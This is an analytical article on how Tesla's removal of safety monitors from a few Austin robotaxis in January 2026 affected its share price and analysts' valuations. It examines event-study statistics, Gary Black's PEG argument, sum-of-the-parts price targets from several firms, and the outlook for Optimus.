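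On that count, the abnormal return of 3.2% was worth about $46 billion. One standard deviation was worth about $42 billion, so Tesla routinely gains or loses that much in a day for no particular reason. News would have to add more than $80 billion to Tesla's value to reach two standard deviations. An event study with daily prices can therefore detect only very large effects for a company this big and this volatile. Even if the rides were worth $30 billion to investors, the method could not distinguish that gain from noise.

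Uber's loss was much smaller in dollars than Tesla's gain. Uber was worth about $168 billion in mid-December, according to Stock Alarm's *Uber Technologies, Inc*. Its fall of $1.16 a share over the two days comes to about $2.4 billion. Tesla gained about 25 times that in one day, which was more than a third of Uber's total value. So even if investors did expect Tesla to take business from Uber, that can't explain most of Tesla's gain.

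### What else could have moved the shares

Waymo opened its robotaxi service to paying riders in Miami on the same day. The service covered 60 square miles, and nearly 10,000 residents had already signed up to try it, Asianet Newsable reported. Miami was Waymo's sixth market in the United States.

Waymo's Miami opening was arguably worse news for Uber and Lyft than Tesla's rides, because Waymo was entering a new city, while Tesla had taken the monitors out of two or three cars in a city where it already operated. But Uber and Lyft shares had each fallen about 10% when Waymo announced the Miami plan in December 2024, and investors learned only the exact date on 22 January. Investors also expected Tesla's rides, but were less sure when they would start.

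Bloomberg's report doesn't establish that Musk's post moved all three shares. It said that Tesla rose after the post, but only that Uber and Lyft fell during trading that day, which could have been before the post. Readers could easily conclude that the post caused all three moves, because the report described them in consecutive sentences. Waymo's opening could well explain some of Lyft's fall, but it's a poor explanation for Tesla's rise, as a rival's expansion isn't normally a reason to buy a company's shares.

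The wider market was also recovering that week. The S&P 500 fell 2.06% on Tuesday 20 January, according to Zacks, after President Trump threatened tariffs in a dispute over Greenland. He then dropped the threat, and the index regained about 1.2% on Wednesday and another 0.55% on Thursday, which still left it 0.4% down for the week.

Omotosho credited Tesla's rise to this recovery and didn't mention robotaxis, even though he wrote at 2:25 p.m. His explanation is weak. He gave the S&P 500's gain as 1.2%, which matches Wednesday's gain and is more than twice Thursday's. Thursday's market gain could explain all of Tesla's rise only if Tesla had a beta of about 7.5.

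A better version of his argument is that a share investors sold in a panic may rebound by more than its beta predicts once the panic is over, and the event study would wrongly count the extra gain as abnormal. Tesla had dropped to $423.64 during trading on Tuesday, its lowest price in seven weeks, according to Trading Economics' *Tesla Stock Price Hits 7-week Low* (2026), and had regained less than $8 by Wednesday's close. It's hard to say how large this rebound effect was. It would apply less to Lyft, which fell while the market was recovering.

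Other news may also have affected Tesla's shares. The insurer Lemonade had launched a policy for cars that use Tesla's driving software, with discounts of up to 50%, and Morgan Stanley's analysts thought this strengthened the case for the software. Tesla was also due to report its quarterly results the following Wednesday, and some investors may have been buying or selling ahead of that. Trendlyne attributed Thursday's rise to the start of Cybertruck deliveries in the United Arab Emirates, but that seems unlikely to explain a $60 billion increase in Tesla's market value.

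Schwab Network's *Thursday's Final Takeaways* (2026) credited the robotaxi news for the rise, as Molla did. This is the most plausible explanation, partly because Bloomberg reported that Tesla shares reached a new intraday high after the post. But the range of explanations shows how easy it is to find a reason for a price move after the fact. A journalist who has to explain a 4% rise will usually find some news about the company and credit the most prominent piece.

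### What minute-by-minute prices could settle

A daily price change reflects everything that happened between one close and the next. On 22 January that included Musk's appearance at Davos, Waymo's opening, the market's recovery, and posts by Musk and Elluswamy. An event study on daily data produces one abnormal return for all of these events together, and changing the beta cannot separate their effects.

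With a price for every minute, a researcher could look at a short period around the post, say from five minutes before it to 25 minutes after. The market would normally move very little in half an hour, so beta would hardly matter. Tesla's own random movement would also be much smaller. A trading day has 13 half-hours, and random moves grow with the square root of time, so a standard deviation of 2.9% a day works out at about 0.8% per half-hour. (This ignores moves that happen overnight, and the fact that trading is usually livelier near the open and the close.)

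A half-hour window is much more precise than a full day. If the post lifted Tesla by 2%, that would be only 0.7 standard deviations over a full day, too small to distinguish from noise. Over half an hour it would be about 2.5 standard deviations, which is fairly convincing. The same test would also show if the post did nothing and Tesla had made most of its gain in the morning.

The timing of Uber's and Lyft's falls would also be worth checking. If both shares dropped within minutes of Musk's post, Tesla's rides would be the obvious cause, whereas a drop when Waymo made its Miami announcement would point to Waymo. The order of Lyft's high and low would help too. Lyft was up as much as 2.7% and down as much as 3.7% during the day. If the high came just before the post and the low just after, the news took more than 6% off the share price, a larger reaction than the intraday fall Bloomberg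 reported. If the low came first, Lyft was recovering when Musk posted.

A researcher would have to choose carefully when to start measuring the share moves. Musk was sharing somebody else's video, so the rides were public before his post, and traders who follow Tesla closely could already have bought shares. Measuring from his post would miss those purchases. Elluswamy posted so soon after Musk that the responses to the two posts probably overlap. Even minute-by-minute prices might not show what investors would have paid if they had believed for the rest of the afternoon that Tesla had removed the monitors from the whole fleet.

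## Gary Black's view: a catalyst, but not a reason to buy the shares

Gary Black, managing partner of the investment firm The Future Fund, welcomed Tesla's news of 22 January but still didn't want to own its shares. "We continue to like TSLA the company; we don't like $TSLA the stock," he wrote that day in a post quoted in *Tesla’s Fully Autonomous Robotaxi Is Finally Here* (Ashraf, 2026).

According to Shaikh (2026), in *Gary Black Likes Elon Musk's Tesla But Not TSLA*, Black bought Tesla shares in 2019 because he thought no other carmaker could build good electric cars as cheaply, and Tesla became his fund's largest holding. Fortune (2025) reported that he sold the fund's entire stake in late May 2025, leaving it without Tesla shares for the first time since 2021.

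Teslarati's *Tesla analyst's firm has sold its entire TSLA position* gives the share price as $358, or 188 times the profit per share that analysts expected for 2025. They had cut that estimate by 40% since January. Black thought the shares were worth $310 each, based on his forecast that Tesla would earn $12 a share in 2030. He also thought the coming robotaxi launch in Austin was more likely to hurt the price than help it.

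The launch went well, and by the close on 22 January the shares were 26% above his selling price. In April 2026 he said the sale had been the "right call", according to Benzinga's *Gary Black Says Exiting Tesla Position Last Year Was The 'Right Call'* (2026). Tesla had just closed at $360.59, less than $3 above his selling price, so he had given up almost nothing by selling and had been free to invest the money elsewhere for ten months.

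### What he said before the monitors came out

In August 2025 Black wasn't impressed with Tesla's software. He cited volunteer-collected data showing 449 miles between "critical disengagements", when a driver has to take over to avoid danger. By 12 November the figure was nearly 4,000 miles for the latest version. In a post that day, he called the removal of safety monitors Tesla's "next major catalyst" and said it would signal "an imminent scale up" (quoted in Jain, 2025, *Gary Black Says This Is The Next Major Catalyst For TSLA Stock*).

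He repeated this in two posts in December, but specified that the catalyst was removing the monitors from "all Robotaxis". Benzinga's *Gary Black Outlines Major Catalyst For Tesla Amid FSD Improvements, Robotaxi Expansion* (2025) quotes the first post, from 2 December, and Gary Black Tracker (2025) copied the second, from 16 December.

Black wrote on 26 December that investors knew about Musk's promise to remove the monitors from some or all of the Austin cars, and that the share price probably reflected it, according to Gary Black Tracker. His P/E figures for Tesla, 180 on 19 November and 210 in mid-December, give this some support. Investors were paying about a sixth more for the same expected profit before any member of the public had ridden without a monitor.

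This seems to conflict with his calling the removal "a key positive catalyst" on 22 January, because news that is fully priced in doesn't move a share. Both statements can be true if investors had only partly believed Musk. Tesla's abnormal return of 3.2% that day was within its normal range, so it doesn't show whether the news was already priced in.

### The argument

Black's case, put together from his posts, goes like this:

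1. Removing the monitors signals that Tesla will soon run driverless cars in other places.
2. That expansion would be good for the shares.
3. But the shares already cost about 200 times the profit that analysts expect for 2026, a price that assumes robotaxis will succeed.
4. Other companies already run driverless taxis, and Nvidia, the chipmaker, may sell similar technology to other carmakers, so Tesla won't have the market to itself.

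He therefore thinks Tesla is a good company but its shares are too expensive. Even so, he wouldn't bet on them falling. In January he called Tesla "too good a company" to short, according to *Tesla Is ‘Too Good A Company’ To Be Shorted, Says Gary Black* (Ashraf, 2026).

On 10 February, Black wrote that Tesla could reach $500 if it had hundreds of robotaxis without monitors in new cities (Shaikh, 2026, *Tesla To $500?*). The shares closed at $425.21 that day. If they would be worth $500 after a success and $310, Black's old valuation, after a failure, a buyer stood to gain $75 or lose $115 and needed a chance of success above 60% to break even. This is only a rough illustration, because Black gave the two figures nine months apart. An investor who put the chance at 50% could agree that expansion was the next big catalyst and still not buy.

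In his 16 December post, Black said that Alphabet, Baidu, Pony AI, WeRide and Amazon were together completing 750,000 paid driverless rides a week. By the end of the year, Tesla's paying passengers had travelled just over 600,000 miles in total, always with a monitor aboard. Black's figure is strong evidence that several companies can make the technology work, but weaker evidence that Tesla will face five rivals in every city, because Baidu, Pony AI and WeRide are Chinese companies and a ride in China doesn't take a customer from Tesla in Texas.

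Nvidia was a more speculative threat. It had just presented Alpamayo, self-driving technology for carmakers, which Black said "democratizes autonomy". Carmakers would still have to build it into a car, prove that the car was safe and find passengers.

Competition matters more to Black's argument than the P/E does. He had owned Amazon before it made a profit, when its P/E was, as he put it, infinite. He invested because Amazon's warehouse network let it deliver the next day, which other retailers couldn't match. He had seen a similar advantage in Tesla's electric cars until competitors caught up, and he expected them to catch up in self-driving too. An investor who thinks Tesla will keep a long lead in driverless cars could accept everything else Black says and still buy the shares.

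### Dividing the P/E by growth

Black's usual way of showing that Tesla is expensive is the price-to-earnings-to-growth ratio, or PEG. This is the P/E divided by the yearly growth in profit per share that analysts expect, written as a whole number. On 29 December he used a P/E of 213 and growth of 35%, according to Blockchain.News' *Tesla Stock TSLA Robotaxi Catalyst* (2025):

213 ÷ 35 = 6.1

He had given almost the same figures two weeks earlier, in a post quoted by Jain (2025), in *Is TSLA Stock Fully Priced For Autonomy?*

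His P/E is about half the 425 calculated from Tesla's 2025 profit, partly because he divides by the larger profit expected for 2026. He also uses adjusted profit, which leaves out items such as losses on cryptocurrency. In December, The Motley Fool's *275 times earnings! Am I the only person who thinks Tesla’s stock* (2025) calculated Tesla's P/E as 275 using adjusted profit for the previous four quarters and 339 without the adjustment.

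The PEG is based on the idea that a fast-growing company deserves a higher P/E. A company with a P/E of 20 and growth of 20% has a PEG of 1, and so does one with a P/E of 40 and growth of 40%. A common rule of thumb is that a PEG below 1 is good value. Tesla, with a P/E of 213, would need profit growth of more than 213% a year to meet that test.

Few large technology companies meet it either, so a comparison is more useful. In a later post, Black gave Tesla a PEG of 6, against 1.8 for Nvidia, 1.6 for Amazon, 1.5 for Alphabet and 1.2 for Meta, according to Stocktwits' *TSLA Stock Climbs Premarket, But Gary Black Says Rising Oil, Bond Yields*. TheStreet Pro calculated year-end ratios of more than 9 for Tesla and 0.60 for Nvidia. Both sets of figures show Tesla as far more expensive than Nvidia relative to expected growth, but they differ so much that a PEG of 6.1 is much less precise than it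 looks.

The PEG is a crude measure for any company because it doesn't account for how long the growth lasts. Black's 35% covers 2026 to 2030, according to Webull's *Gary Black Says Tesla's Valuation Is So Stretched That Most Institutional Investors*. Four years of growth at that rate multiplies profit by 3.3. If the share price stayed where it was, the P/E would fall from 213 to 64. For shareholders to earn 8% a year, the P/E in 2030 would have to be 87, which investors would pay only if they still expected enormous growth. If they would pay only 30 times profit, Tesla's profit would have to grow 76% a year to give the same return. This calculation supports Black's view more clearly than the PEG does.

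The ratio suits Tesla particularly badly because much of the company's value depends on businesses that may or may not work. Imagine a company that expects to earn $2 a share in 2026 and is developing a new product:

| Outcome | Chance | Profit per share in 2030 | Yearly growth | PEG at a P/E of 213 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product fails | 80% | $3.00 | 10.7% | 20 |
| The product succeeds | 20% | $21.00 | 80% | 2.7 |
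| Average | | $6.60 | 35% | 6.1 |

The average matches Black's figures for Tesla, but the company will never grow at 35%. It will turn out to be either absurdly expensive or much closer to a normal growth company, and a PEG of 6.1 fits neither outcome. The calculation also leaves out everything after 2030, when a bull might expect robotaxis and Optimus to earn most of their money.

The growth estimate is uncertain. In May, Black forecast a profit of $12 a share for 2030. His mid-December P/E implies earnings of about $2.26 a share for 2026. Earnings would have to grow 52% a year to reach $12 from there, which would lower the PEG to 4.1.

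However, the profit figure may make Tesla look stronger than it is. Fortune (2026) calculated that almost 40% of the company's 2025 profit came from selling regulatory credits and digital assets, and Musk admits that the credit income will eventually end.

### Does taking the monitors out of a few cars signal expansion?

Tesla knows more about its software's failures than investors do, so they can learn something from its decision to let the public ride without a monitor. A serious crash would damage the whole robotaxi project, so Tesla would presumably keep its monitors if it expected one soon. The more cars it sends out without them, the more confident it must be.

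Running two or three driverless cars doesn't require much confidence in the software. Suppose each car drives 100 miles a day and the software makes a critical mistake every 4,000 miles, roughly the figure Black cited in November. Three cars would make one such mistake about every 13 days, while a fleet of 1,000 would make 25 a day.

Not every critical mistake causes a crash, and the robotaxis may have had better software than the cars whose owners supplied the data. But even the standard Black set for Tesla would be too low for a large fleet. He wanted one critical disengagement per 10,000 miles, according to Stocktwits' *Gary Black Pushes Back On Musk’s Autonomy Hype*. At that rate, 1,000 cars would make ten critical mistakes a day. (He called this "99.999% efficacy", but one failure in 10,000 miles is 99.99%.) Software that is far from ready for 1,000 cars could therefore run three cars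 for weeks without an accident, especially with chase cars behind them.

Tesla also had reasons to start driverless rides whether or not it was ready to expand. Musk had missed his year-end deadline three weeks earlier, and the company would soon face investors' questions when it reported quarterly results.

Those results came with a list of cities where Tesla expected to open Robotaxi in the first half of 2026, including several in Texas and Florida, Sherwood News reported. The list was weak evidence that expansion was imminent, because Musk had already named Dallas, Houston, Miami, Phoenix and Las Vegas in November, when every robotaxi still had a monitor. Investors already knew that Tesla wanted to expand, but they could learn little from a few cars in Austin about whether it was able to.

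Black still treated the matter as open after the announcement. On 27 January, five days later, he wrote that the important thing in Tesla's results would be Musk's comments on when the monitors would come out in Austin and the Bay Area, and how quickly the company would expand, according to Gary Black Tracker (2026). Two weeks after that, he was asking for hundreds of cars in new cities. This was much more than he had asked for in November, when he said that removing the monitors would itself be the signal. In his defence, his December posts had specified removing them from all the robotaxis, and Tesla had removed them from two or three out of about 50.

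The January removal of safety monitors turned out to be a poor signal of "imminent" expansion. In July, Black put the number of Teslas running without monitors at about 40, compared with 3,500 Waymo cars, according to Benzinga's *Tesla Trailing Alphabet's Waymo on Robotaxis Without Safety Monitors, Says Gary Black* (2026).

His claim that expansion matters to the share price held up better. Tesla shares fell 14.5% on 23 July after managers said they would be cautious about adding cars, and Black attributed the fall to that caution in Benzinga's *Gary Black Says Tesla's 14% Post-Earnings Selloff Shows Investors Took Management's 'Caution'* (2026). But Tesla had also reported an adjusted profit of 33 cents a share, below the 50 cents analysts expected, so the slow rollout can't explain the whole fall.

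### The bulls' reply: Tesla builds its own cars

Many Tesla investors accept that Waymo is ahead but think it won't matter. Waymo has to get its cars from other manufacturers, while Tesla makes its own. Tasha Keeney of the fund manager ARK Invest said in January that the question was no longer whether robotaxis work but how large a fleet companies can build, Asianet Newsable reported. She expected rides to get cheaper for companies that make their own cars and keep them in frequent use.

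Tesla delivered about 4,500 cars a day in 2025, more than Waymo's entire fleet in July 2026. If its software were good enough, Tesla could build a larger robotaxi fleet than Waymo's with a small fraction of a month's production.

Black had answered this argument in August 2025, in a post copied by Gary Black Tracker. He wrote that between 2020 and 2023 bulls had wrongly predicted that Tesla would bankrupt the older carmakers because nobody else made so much of the car in-house or built electric cars so profitably. The comparison is a fair warning about overconfidence, but the older carmakers already had factories, while Waymo has none. It becomes more convincing if Nvidia or another company supplies those carmakers with self-driving software, since they could then build robotaxis in large numbers too.

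He also doubts that Tesla's ability to build more cars will bring it more passengers. In April 2026 he wrote that he saw no evidence Tesla had "the marketing muscle to dominate" a crowded market, according to Gary Black Tracker (2026). This is a reasonable objection to forecasts that assume every extra car will be busy, but it is weaker if Tesla can charge much less than its rivals, because cheap rides need less marketing.

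In January 2026, though, Tesla had enough cars and passengers. It already had far more robotaxis in Austin than it was willing to run without a safety monitor. Its factories would give it an advantage over Waymo only once it trusted the software. Every month of delay gave Waymo time to order more cars and other carmakers time to find their own software.

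## How analysts tied the news to the value of self-driving and Optimus

Black judged Tesla by dividing its share price by its profit. Many bank analysts instead value each of Tesla's businesses separately and add up the results, a method called **sum-of-the-parts valuation**. In the example of the invented company, the two parts were the $30 business and the 20% chance of a $100 product, which was worth $20.

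For each part, an analyst forecasts sales and profit, often 15 years ahead, and works out what that future money is worth today. If the business might never work, the analyst reduces its value. Dividing by the number of shares gives a value per share. This method suits Tesla better than a P/E ratio because it separates the businesses that already earn money from those that don't, but the analyst has to guess many more numbers.

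### Morgan Stanley's breakdown

When the unsupervised rides began, Morgan Stanley's price target for Tesla was $425. Andrew Percoco and his team at the bank had set it in early December. *Tesla Shares Slip After Morgan Stanley Downgrades To Equal-Weight From Overweight*, a reposted news report (awesomecapital, 2025), lists the target's five parts. A week after the rides began, Percoco, Haigian and colleagues lowered the target to $415 in *Exit Model X/S, Enter Robots*. They also valued each part in a bear case, where most things go badly for Tesla, and a bull case, where most go well.

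| Part | Target on 22 January | Target on 29 January | Bear case | Bull case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD and other services | $145 | $145 | $50 | $254 |
| Robotaxis | $125 | $125 | $43 | $206 |
| Optimus | $60 | $60 | $0 | $225 |
| Cars | $55 | $45 | $23 | $80 |
| Energy | $40 | $40 | $19 | $80 |
| **Total per share** | **$425** | **$415** | **$135** | **$845** |

Cars brought in 73% of Tesla's revenue in 2025 but made up only 13% of the $425. Even the $45 in the later version depends on Tesla selling 8.5 million cars in 2040, about five times as many as in 2025.

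The largest part of Morgan Stanley's valuation is FSD, which the bank groups with charging, maintenance and content subscriptions. Its analysts assume that by 2040, 80% of potential customers will pay an average of $240 a month, more than double the $99 that an FSD subscription cost in January 2026. Owners might well pay that for software that lets them stop watching the road, so the driverless rides in Austin matter to this part of the valuation too. Fund manager Ross Gerber instead thought Tesla would end up giving the software away within five years, Asianet Newsable reported.

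The analysts assumed about 5 million robotaxis in 2040, with fares of about $1.33 a mile. They expected 1,000 by the end of 2026 and about 30,000 by the end of the decade. Teslarati's *Tesla gets bold Robotaxi prediction from Wall Street firm* adds a forecast of one million by 2035. Assuming each car drives 50,000 miles a year, 30,000 cars would bring in about $2 billion a year at that fare, or 2% of Tesla's 2025 revenue. Nearly all of the $125 therefore has to come from the 2030s and later. An investor who wants 10.9% a year, the rate Morgan Stanley used for the car business, would need $125 today to grow to about $530 by 2040.

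Optimus is the most speculative part of the valuation. The analysts estimated that the robot business would be worth about $120 a share if it worked out as they forecast, then halved that figure.

This detail makes the valuation look more precise than it is. GuruFocus' *Tesla Shares Rises as Morgan Stanley Upgraded Price Target to $430* reports that about a year earlier, when Adam Jonas covered Tesla for Morgan Stanley, the bank valued robotaxis at $90 a share. That estimate assumed 7.5 million cars in 2040 charging $1.46 a mile. Percoco's team expected fewer cars and lower fares per mile, which makes total fares 39% lower if each car drives equally far in both versions, yet its valuation was 39% higher. Being a year closer to 2040 explains about $10 of the increase. The rest must come from other assumptions, such as lower costs.

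### "Pivotal", but no reason to raise the target

Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras to see the road. Waymo's cars also use radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Morgan Stanley described the removal of the monitors as pivotal for proving that cameras are enough, and said that a large camera-only fleet would seriously challenge conventional thinking in the industry. (Asianet Newsable took this from a post by Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla investor who cited the bank's note.)

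While a monitor is aboard, outsiders can't easily tell whether the software or the employee is preventing crashes. Percoco's team expects cheap cameras to give Tesla a lower cost per mile than its rivals. In the bear case, regulators slow the growth of a camera-only fleet, and robotaxis are worth $43 a share instead of $125.

But $125 was already in the target. *Morgan Stanley Hands Tesla Stock A New Rating* (juliachencoding, 2025) quotes Percoco as writing in December that "the catalysts for its non-auto businesses appear priced at current levels". That same month he named three catalysts for the robotaxi business: opening it to the public without a monitor, better safety figures without monitors, and the start of Cybercab production. So he had already allowed for the rides, and on 29 January he changed only the value of the car business, which he cut by $10.

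He rated the shares "equal-weight", meaning he expected them to do about as well as the other stocks his team covers. The $425 target was 5% below Tesla's close on 22 January.

Percoco reached this neutral view without sharing Black's worries about competition. After Nvidia presented its self-driving technology, he wrote that Tesla's lead was "not even close", according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets price target boost, but it’s not all sunshine and rainbows*. Because he thought Tesla was winning and still couldn't justify $449, his rating is better evidence than Black's that the price already allowed for success. His $415 target still isn't cheap by the standard Black used in his P/E objection, since it values Tesla at 50 times the EBITDA Percoco forecasts for 2030.

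Percoco thought the shares could reach his bull case, then $860, within 12 months if Tesla made progress on several fronts. It would have to run robotaxis without a safety driver in more places, including some with snowy winters, let car owners use FSD unsupervised, and build more Optimus robots. Investors in the options market, where traders buy contracts that pay out if a share passes a set price, thought this very unlikely. From option prices on 28 January, Morgan Stanley calculated a chance of about 0% that Tesla would be above $845 in a year and 4.1% that it would be below $135. (These aren't pure forecasts, because traders will pay extra for protection against a fall.)

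Tesla already had more than 500 robotaxis by late January, while Morgan Stanley had estimated about 200. Tesla could therefore meet the forecast of 1,000 by the end of 2026 without doubling its fleet. Nearly all of its robotaxis still had an employee aboard, and Percoco's team wrote that the number to watch was how many ran without one.

### ARK's much larger numbers

ARK Invest, Cathie Wood's fund management company, expected far more from Tesla shares. Tesla was the largest holding in its main fund, at about 10%. Oninvest reported that the fund sold 86,139 Tesla shares in January, worth about $39 million at the closing price on 22 January, but Tesla remained the largest holding. ARK therefore had a reason to promote the shares, though it also stood to lose money if its forecast was wrong. Morgan Stanley, another forecaster, also had a stake, disclosing that it owned at least 1% of Tesla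 at the end of 2025.

According to Webull's *Tesla Recently Saw EV Deliveries Decline Nearly 16%*, ARK had a price target of $2,600 for 2029 and expected robotaxis to make up about 90% of Tesla's value by then. FSD subscriptions are the largest part of Morgan Stanley's valuation, but ARK leaves them out of its own because it thinks robotaxis will dwarf them.

On 22 January Keeney, ARK's director of investment analysis, said fares could fall from about $2 a mile to as little as $0.25. That is the lowest profitable fare for a large, busy fleet, and she also expected healthy demand at $0.75 to $1.50. ARK has held this view since at least 2022, when *Autonomous Mobility* (Keeney, 2022) gave the same $0.25 figure.

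A fare that low leaves little money for staff. ARK Invest (2025) assumed ten cars per remote operator at launch and 100 once the business is large. Suppose an operator costs $25 an hour and each car averages 15 miles an hour. With ten cars per operator, the operator would cost 17 cents a mile, or about two-thirds of a 25-cent fare. With 100 cars, the operator would cost less than 2 cents a mile. An employee in a chase car would cost $1.67 a mile.

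Other costs would have to fall too. Morgan Stanley estimated in March 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis could then cost about $0.81 a mile to run, Sherwood News reported. That cost would have to fall by more than two-thirds for a price of $0.25 a mile to be profitable. ARK thinks Tesla's manufacturing will help lower costs. Keeney writes in *Autonomous Vehicles* that Tesla's cars already cost 35% less per mile than Waymo's and that the gap could reach 50%.

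Keeney also said that robotaxi companies could be worth more than $30 trillion in total by 2030. ARK Invest's *Tesla Discloses Robotaxi Roadmap For 2026, & More* (2026) gives about $34 trillion. Tesla would account for only part of that total.

The $34 trillion figure is very hard to believe. ARK Invest's earlier estimate of $28 trillion valued these companies at 15 times their yearly operating profit. At the same multiple, $34 trillion would require an operating profit of about $2.3 trillion a year. ARK has said a robotaxi could generate "thousands of dollars" of cash a year. Even at a generous $20,000 per car, the industry would need about 113 million robotaxis by 2030. That is about 69 times the number of cars Tesla delivered in 2025, and almost five times the 24 million that Keeney thinks could cover all urban driving in the United States. She admits that ARK is taking "a bit of a leap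 of faith" about how many cars other manufacturers will build.

### Wedbush, Deutsche Bank and the rest

Dan Ives of Wedbush had a price target of $600 for Tesla, about a third above the market price. *Tesla Q4 Preview* (Katje, 2026) reported that he expected Tesla to own about 70% of the global self-driving market over the next decade. Two weeks earlier, he had put Tesla's share of the robotaxi market at 80%, but conceded that the company would need to operate in 30 cities in 2026 (Benzinga, 2026). At the end of January, Tesla planned to add seven cities in the first half of the year.

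Ives valued Tesla's self-driving business at $1 trillion, or about $300 a share. Morgan Stanley's figures for robotaxis and FSD, including charging and other services, add up to $270 a share. Ives and Morgan Stanley may therefore not disagree much about self-driving, even though their price targets were $175 apart. Most of that gap would then come from cars, energy and robots.

He and ARK disagree far more, although both are bullish. If 70% of the self-driving market is worth $1 trillion, the whole market is worth about $1.4 trillion, and ARK's figure is 24 times that. The two forecasts cover different periods, but that can't explain a gap that large.

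Deutsche Bank also recommended buying Tesla shares, but its analysts thought the company had to deliver robotaxis in 2026 "to keep investors from asking questions about other parts of the business", as quoted by MotorBiscuit. They expected investors to overlook weak car sales as long as robotaxis and robots made progress. Matt Britzman of the broker Hargreaves Lansdown, who owned Tesla shares himself, similarly said in Reuters' *Tesla Investors Cling Desperately to Musk's Robotaxi Narrative* (2026) that with weak profits likely, Tesla had to keep attention on future growth to support its high valuation.

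In early February Deutsche Bank lowered its target from $500 to $480, mainly because it expected slower car sales and fewer new models. (Its complaint that robotaxis were expanding more slowly than Wall Street expected came in July, according to TIKR's *Deutsche Bank Slashes Tesla Stock Price Target Over Lagging Robotaxi Progress*.)

The bank expected Tesla to have hundreds of thousands of robotaxis by the end of the decade, earning more than $15 billion a year, and FSD to eventually bring in up to $10 billion a year, according to Wallstreetcn's *All in AI! Stop viewing Tesla as just a car company* (2026). At $99 a month, FSD would need 8.4 million subscribers to bring in $10 billion a year. Tesla reported 1.1 million.

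Deutsche Bank's robotaxi forecast was roughly ten times Morgan Stanley's for the same date, but its Tesla price target on 22 January was only 18% higher. A price target is therefore a poor guide to how fast an analyst expects robotaxis to spread.

Mark Delaney of Goldman Sachs was neutral, with a price target of $420. He expected the robotaxi business to grow but thought competition would limit the profit, a view close to Black's. Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research, Tesla's most extreme critic, had a target of $25.28.

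Morningstar made the largest change, raising its fair value estimate from $300 to $400 after Tesla's results on 28 January. It valued robotaxis and Optimus more highly and expected more owners to subscribe to FSD at a higher price. It took the removal of Tesla's employees from some cars as a sign that the software was progressing well. Morgan Stanley did not raise its valuation of any of these businesses after the same news. Morningstar's estimate had been much lower than Morgan Stanley's, and the revision left the two $15 apart.

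| Firm | View of the shares | Value per share around 22 January | After the results of 28 January | What it expected of self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARK Invest | Held them | $2,600 (for 2029) | | Robotaxis make up 90% of Tesla's value |
| Wedbush | Buy | $600 | | Tesla takes 70% of the global market |
| Deutsche Bank | Buy | $500 | $480 | Hundreds of thousands of robotaxis by about 2030 |
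| Morgan Stanley | Neutral | $425 | $415 | 30,000 robotaxis by about 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs | Neutral | $420 | | Competition limits profit |
| Morningstar | Fairly valued after the results | $300 | $400 | Higher value for robotaxis and FSD |
| GLJ Research | Sell | $25.28 | | |

According to Percoco's team, Wall Street's average price target for Tesla was $389.52 at the end of January, 13% below the shares' close on 22 January. Only 41% of analysts recommended buying the shares. Most analysts evidently didn't think the driverless rides in Austin made them cheap.

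### What Musk said about Optimus

On 22 January, Musk himself tied the rides to Optimus, saying the robot's AI would be "100X harder than cars", in a remark quoted by Ashraf. In the comments on the rides that Asianet Newsable reported, Morgan Stanley and Keeney discussed cameras, fleets, fares and insurance, but not robots.

At Davos the same day, Musk said that Optimus robots were doing simple tasks in Tesla's factories and would be on sale to the public by the end of 2027. But on 20 January he had warned that early production of the Cybercab and Optimus would be "agonizingly slow" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*). He explained that almost everything in them was new, and that production speeds up more slowly when a product has many new parts and steps. Barchart (2026) reported that Tesla would make only small numbers of robots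 in 2026, with mass production in 2027 or later. Fast Company Middle East, in *Elon Musk fails to deliver on his Cybercab and Optimus promises*, interpreted the warning as an admission that his production targets had been unrealistic.

Eight days after that warning, Musk announced that Tesla would stop making the Model S and Model X and use the factory space for Optimus. Tesla planned capacity for about a million robots a year. Fortune called the robots "still largely experimental". Tesla's plan to mass-produce them by the end of 2026 surprised Morningstar, which had expected that to be several years away.

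Musk has also said that Optimus will make up 80% of Tesla's value, and that it could add $20 trillion. Both figures are far above what analysts were using. Morgan Stanley's $425 target valued Optimus at $60 a share and the rest of Tesla at $365. If the rest stayed at $365, Optimus would have to be worth $1,460 a share to make up 80% of the total.

Morgan Stanley's bull case values Optimus at about $800 billion, based on the bank's own share count, compared with Musk's $20 trillion. Part of the difference is that Musk was talking about a future value, while the bank was estimating value today. Discounted at 10.9% a year, $20 trillion in 2040 would be worth about $4.7 trillion today, still almost six times the bull case.

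Deutsche Bank's analysts were hopeful about Optimus in the long run, but warned that difficult engineering, a new supply chain and slow early production would limit output for some time. Even with cautious forecasts, estimates of Tesla's value depend heavily on views about the robot. Optimus accounts for $225 of the $710 gap between Morgan Stanley's bear and bull cases, more than any other part of the valuation.

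### Does a driverless car make a useful robot more likely?

Some of what Tesla has built for cars should also help with robots. Percoco's team pointed to its AI training data, chip designs, large-scale manufacturing experience and energy business. Cars and robots both need software that uses camera images to identify what is around them and predict what will happen next, and Tesla can train both kinds in the same data centres. It also has factories and knows how to make motors and batteries cheaply.

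Robotaxis and Optimus could also compete for chips. Musk told investors on 28 January that a shortage of chips and memory might eventually limit both, though not for three or four years.

The training data carries over less well to Optimus. Keeney argues that Tesla leads in self-driving mainly because millions of customers' cars collect video for it. Each recording also captures how a human driver steered and braked, which gives the software an example to copy. Tesla has no comparable fleet of robots in people's homes, and driving videos don't show household tasks such as folding a shirt.

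Controlling hands is another problem that cars don't have. Driving software mainly controls steering, acceleration and braking, while a robot's hand has many joints that have to move together. The hand must also grip an egg more gently than it grips a hammer. Cameras help the robot find the egg but can't directly measure how hard the hand is squeezing.

A humanoid robot's work is also more varied than a robotaxi's. A robotaxi does the same job all day, on roads with lanes, signs and rules, and Tesla can restrict it to streets where it performs well. A household robot would face a different kitchen in every home, and its owner would want it to do several jobs. But a robot can usually stop safely when its software is uncertain, while a car on a busy road often can't. A slow, limited robot might therefore be useful in a factory well before it could work in a home.

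Robotaxis have an existing market, while Optimus had no paying customers in January 2026. People already spend billions of dollars a month on Uber rides, so Tesla knows that they want the service and roughly what they will pay.

Musk's comparison is a reason to doubt his timetable. He began talking about Tesla robotaxis in 2016, and Tesla took until January 2026 to carry the public in two or three cars without a monitor. If the software for Optimus is really 100 times harder, Tesla is very unlikely to have a robot that can do most household jobs by the end of 2027. It could still meet the date by selling a robot that does only a few things.

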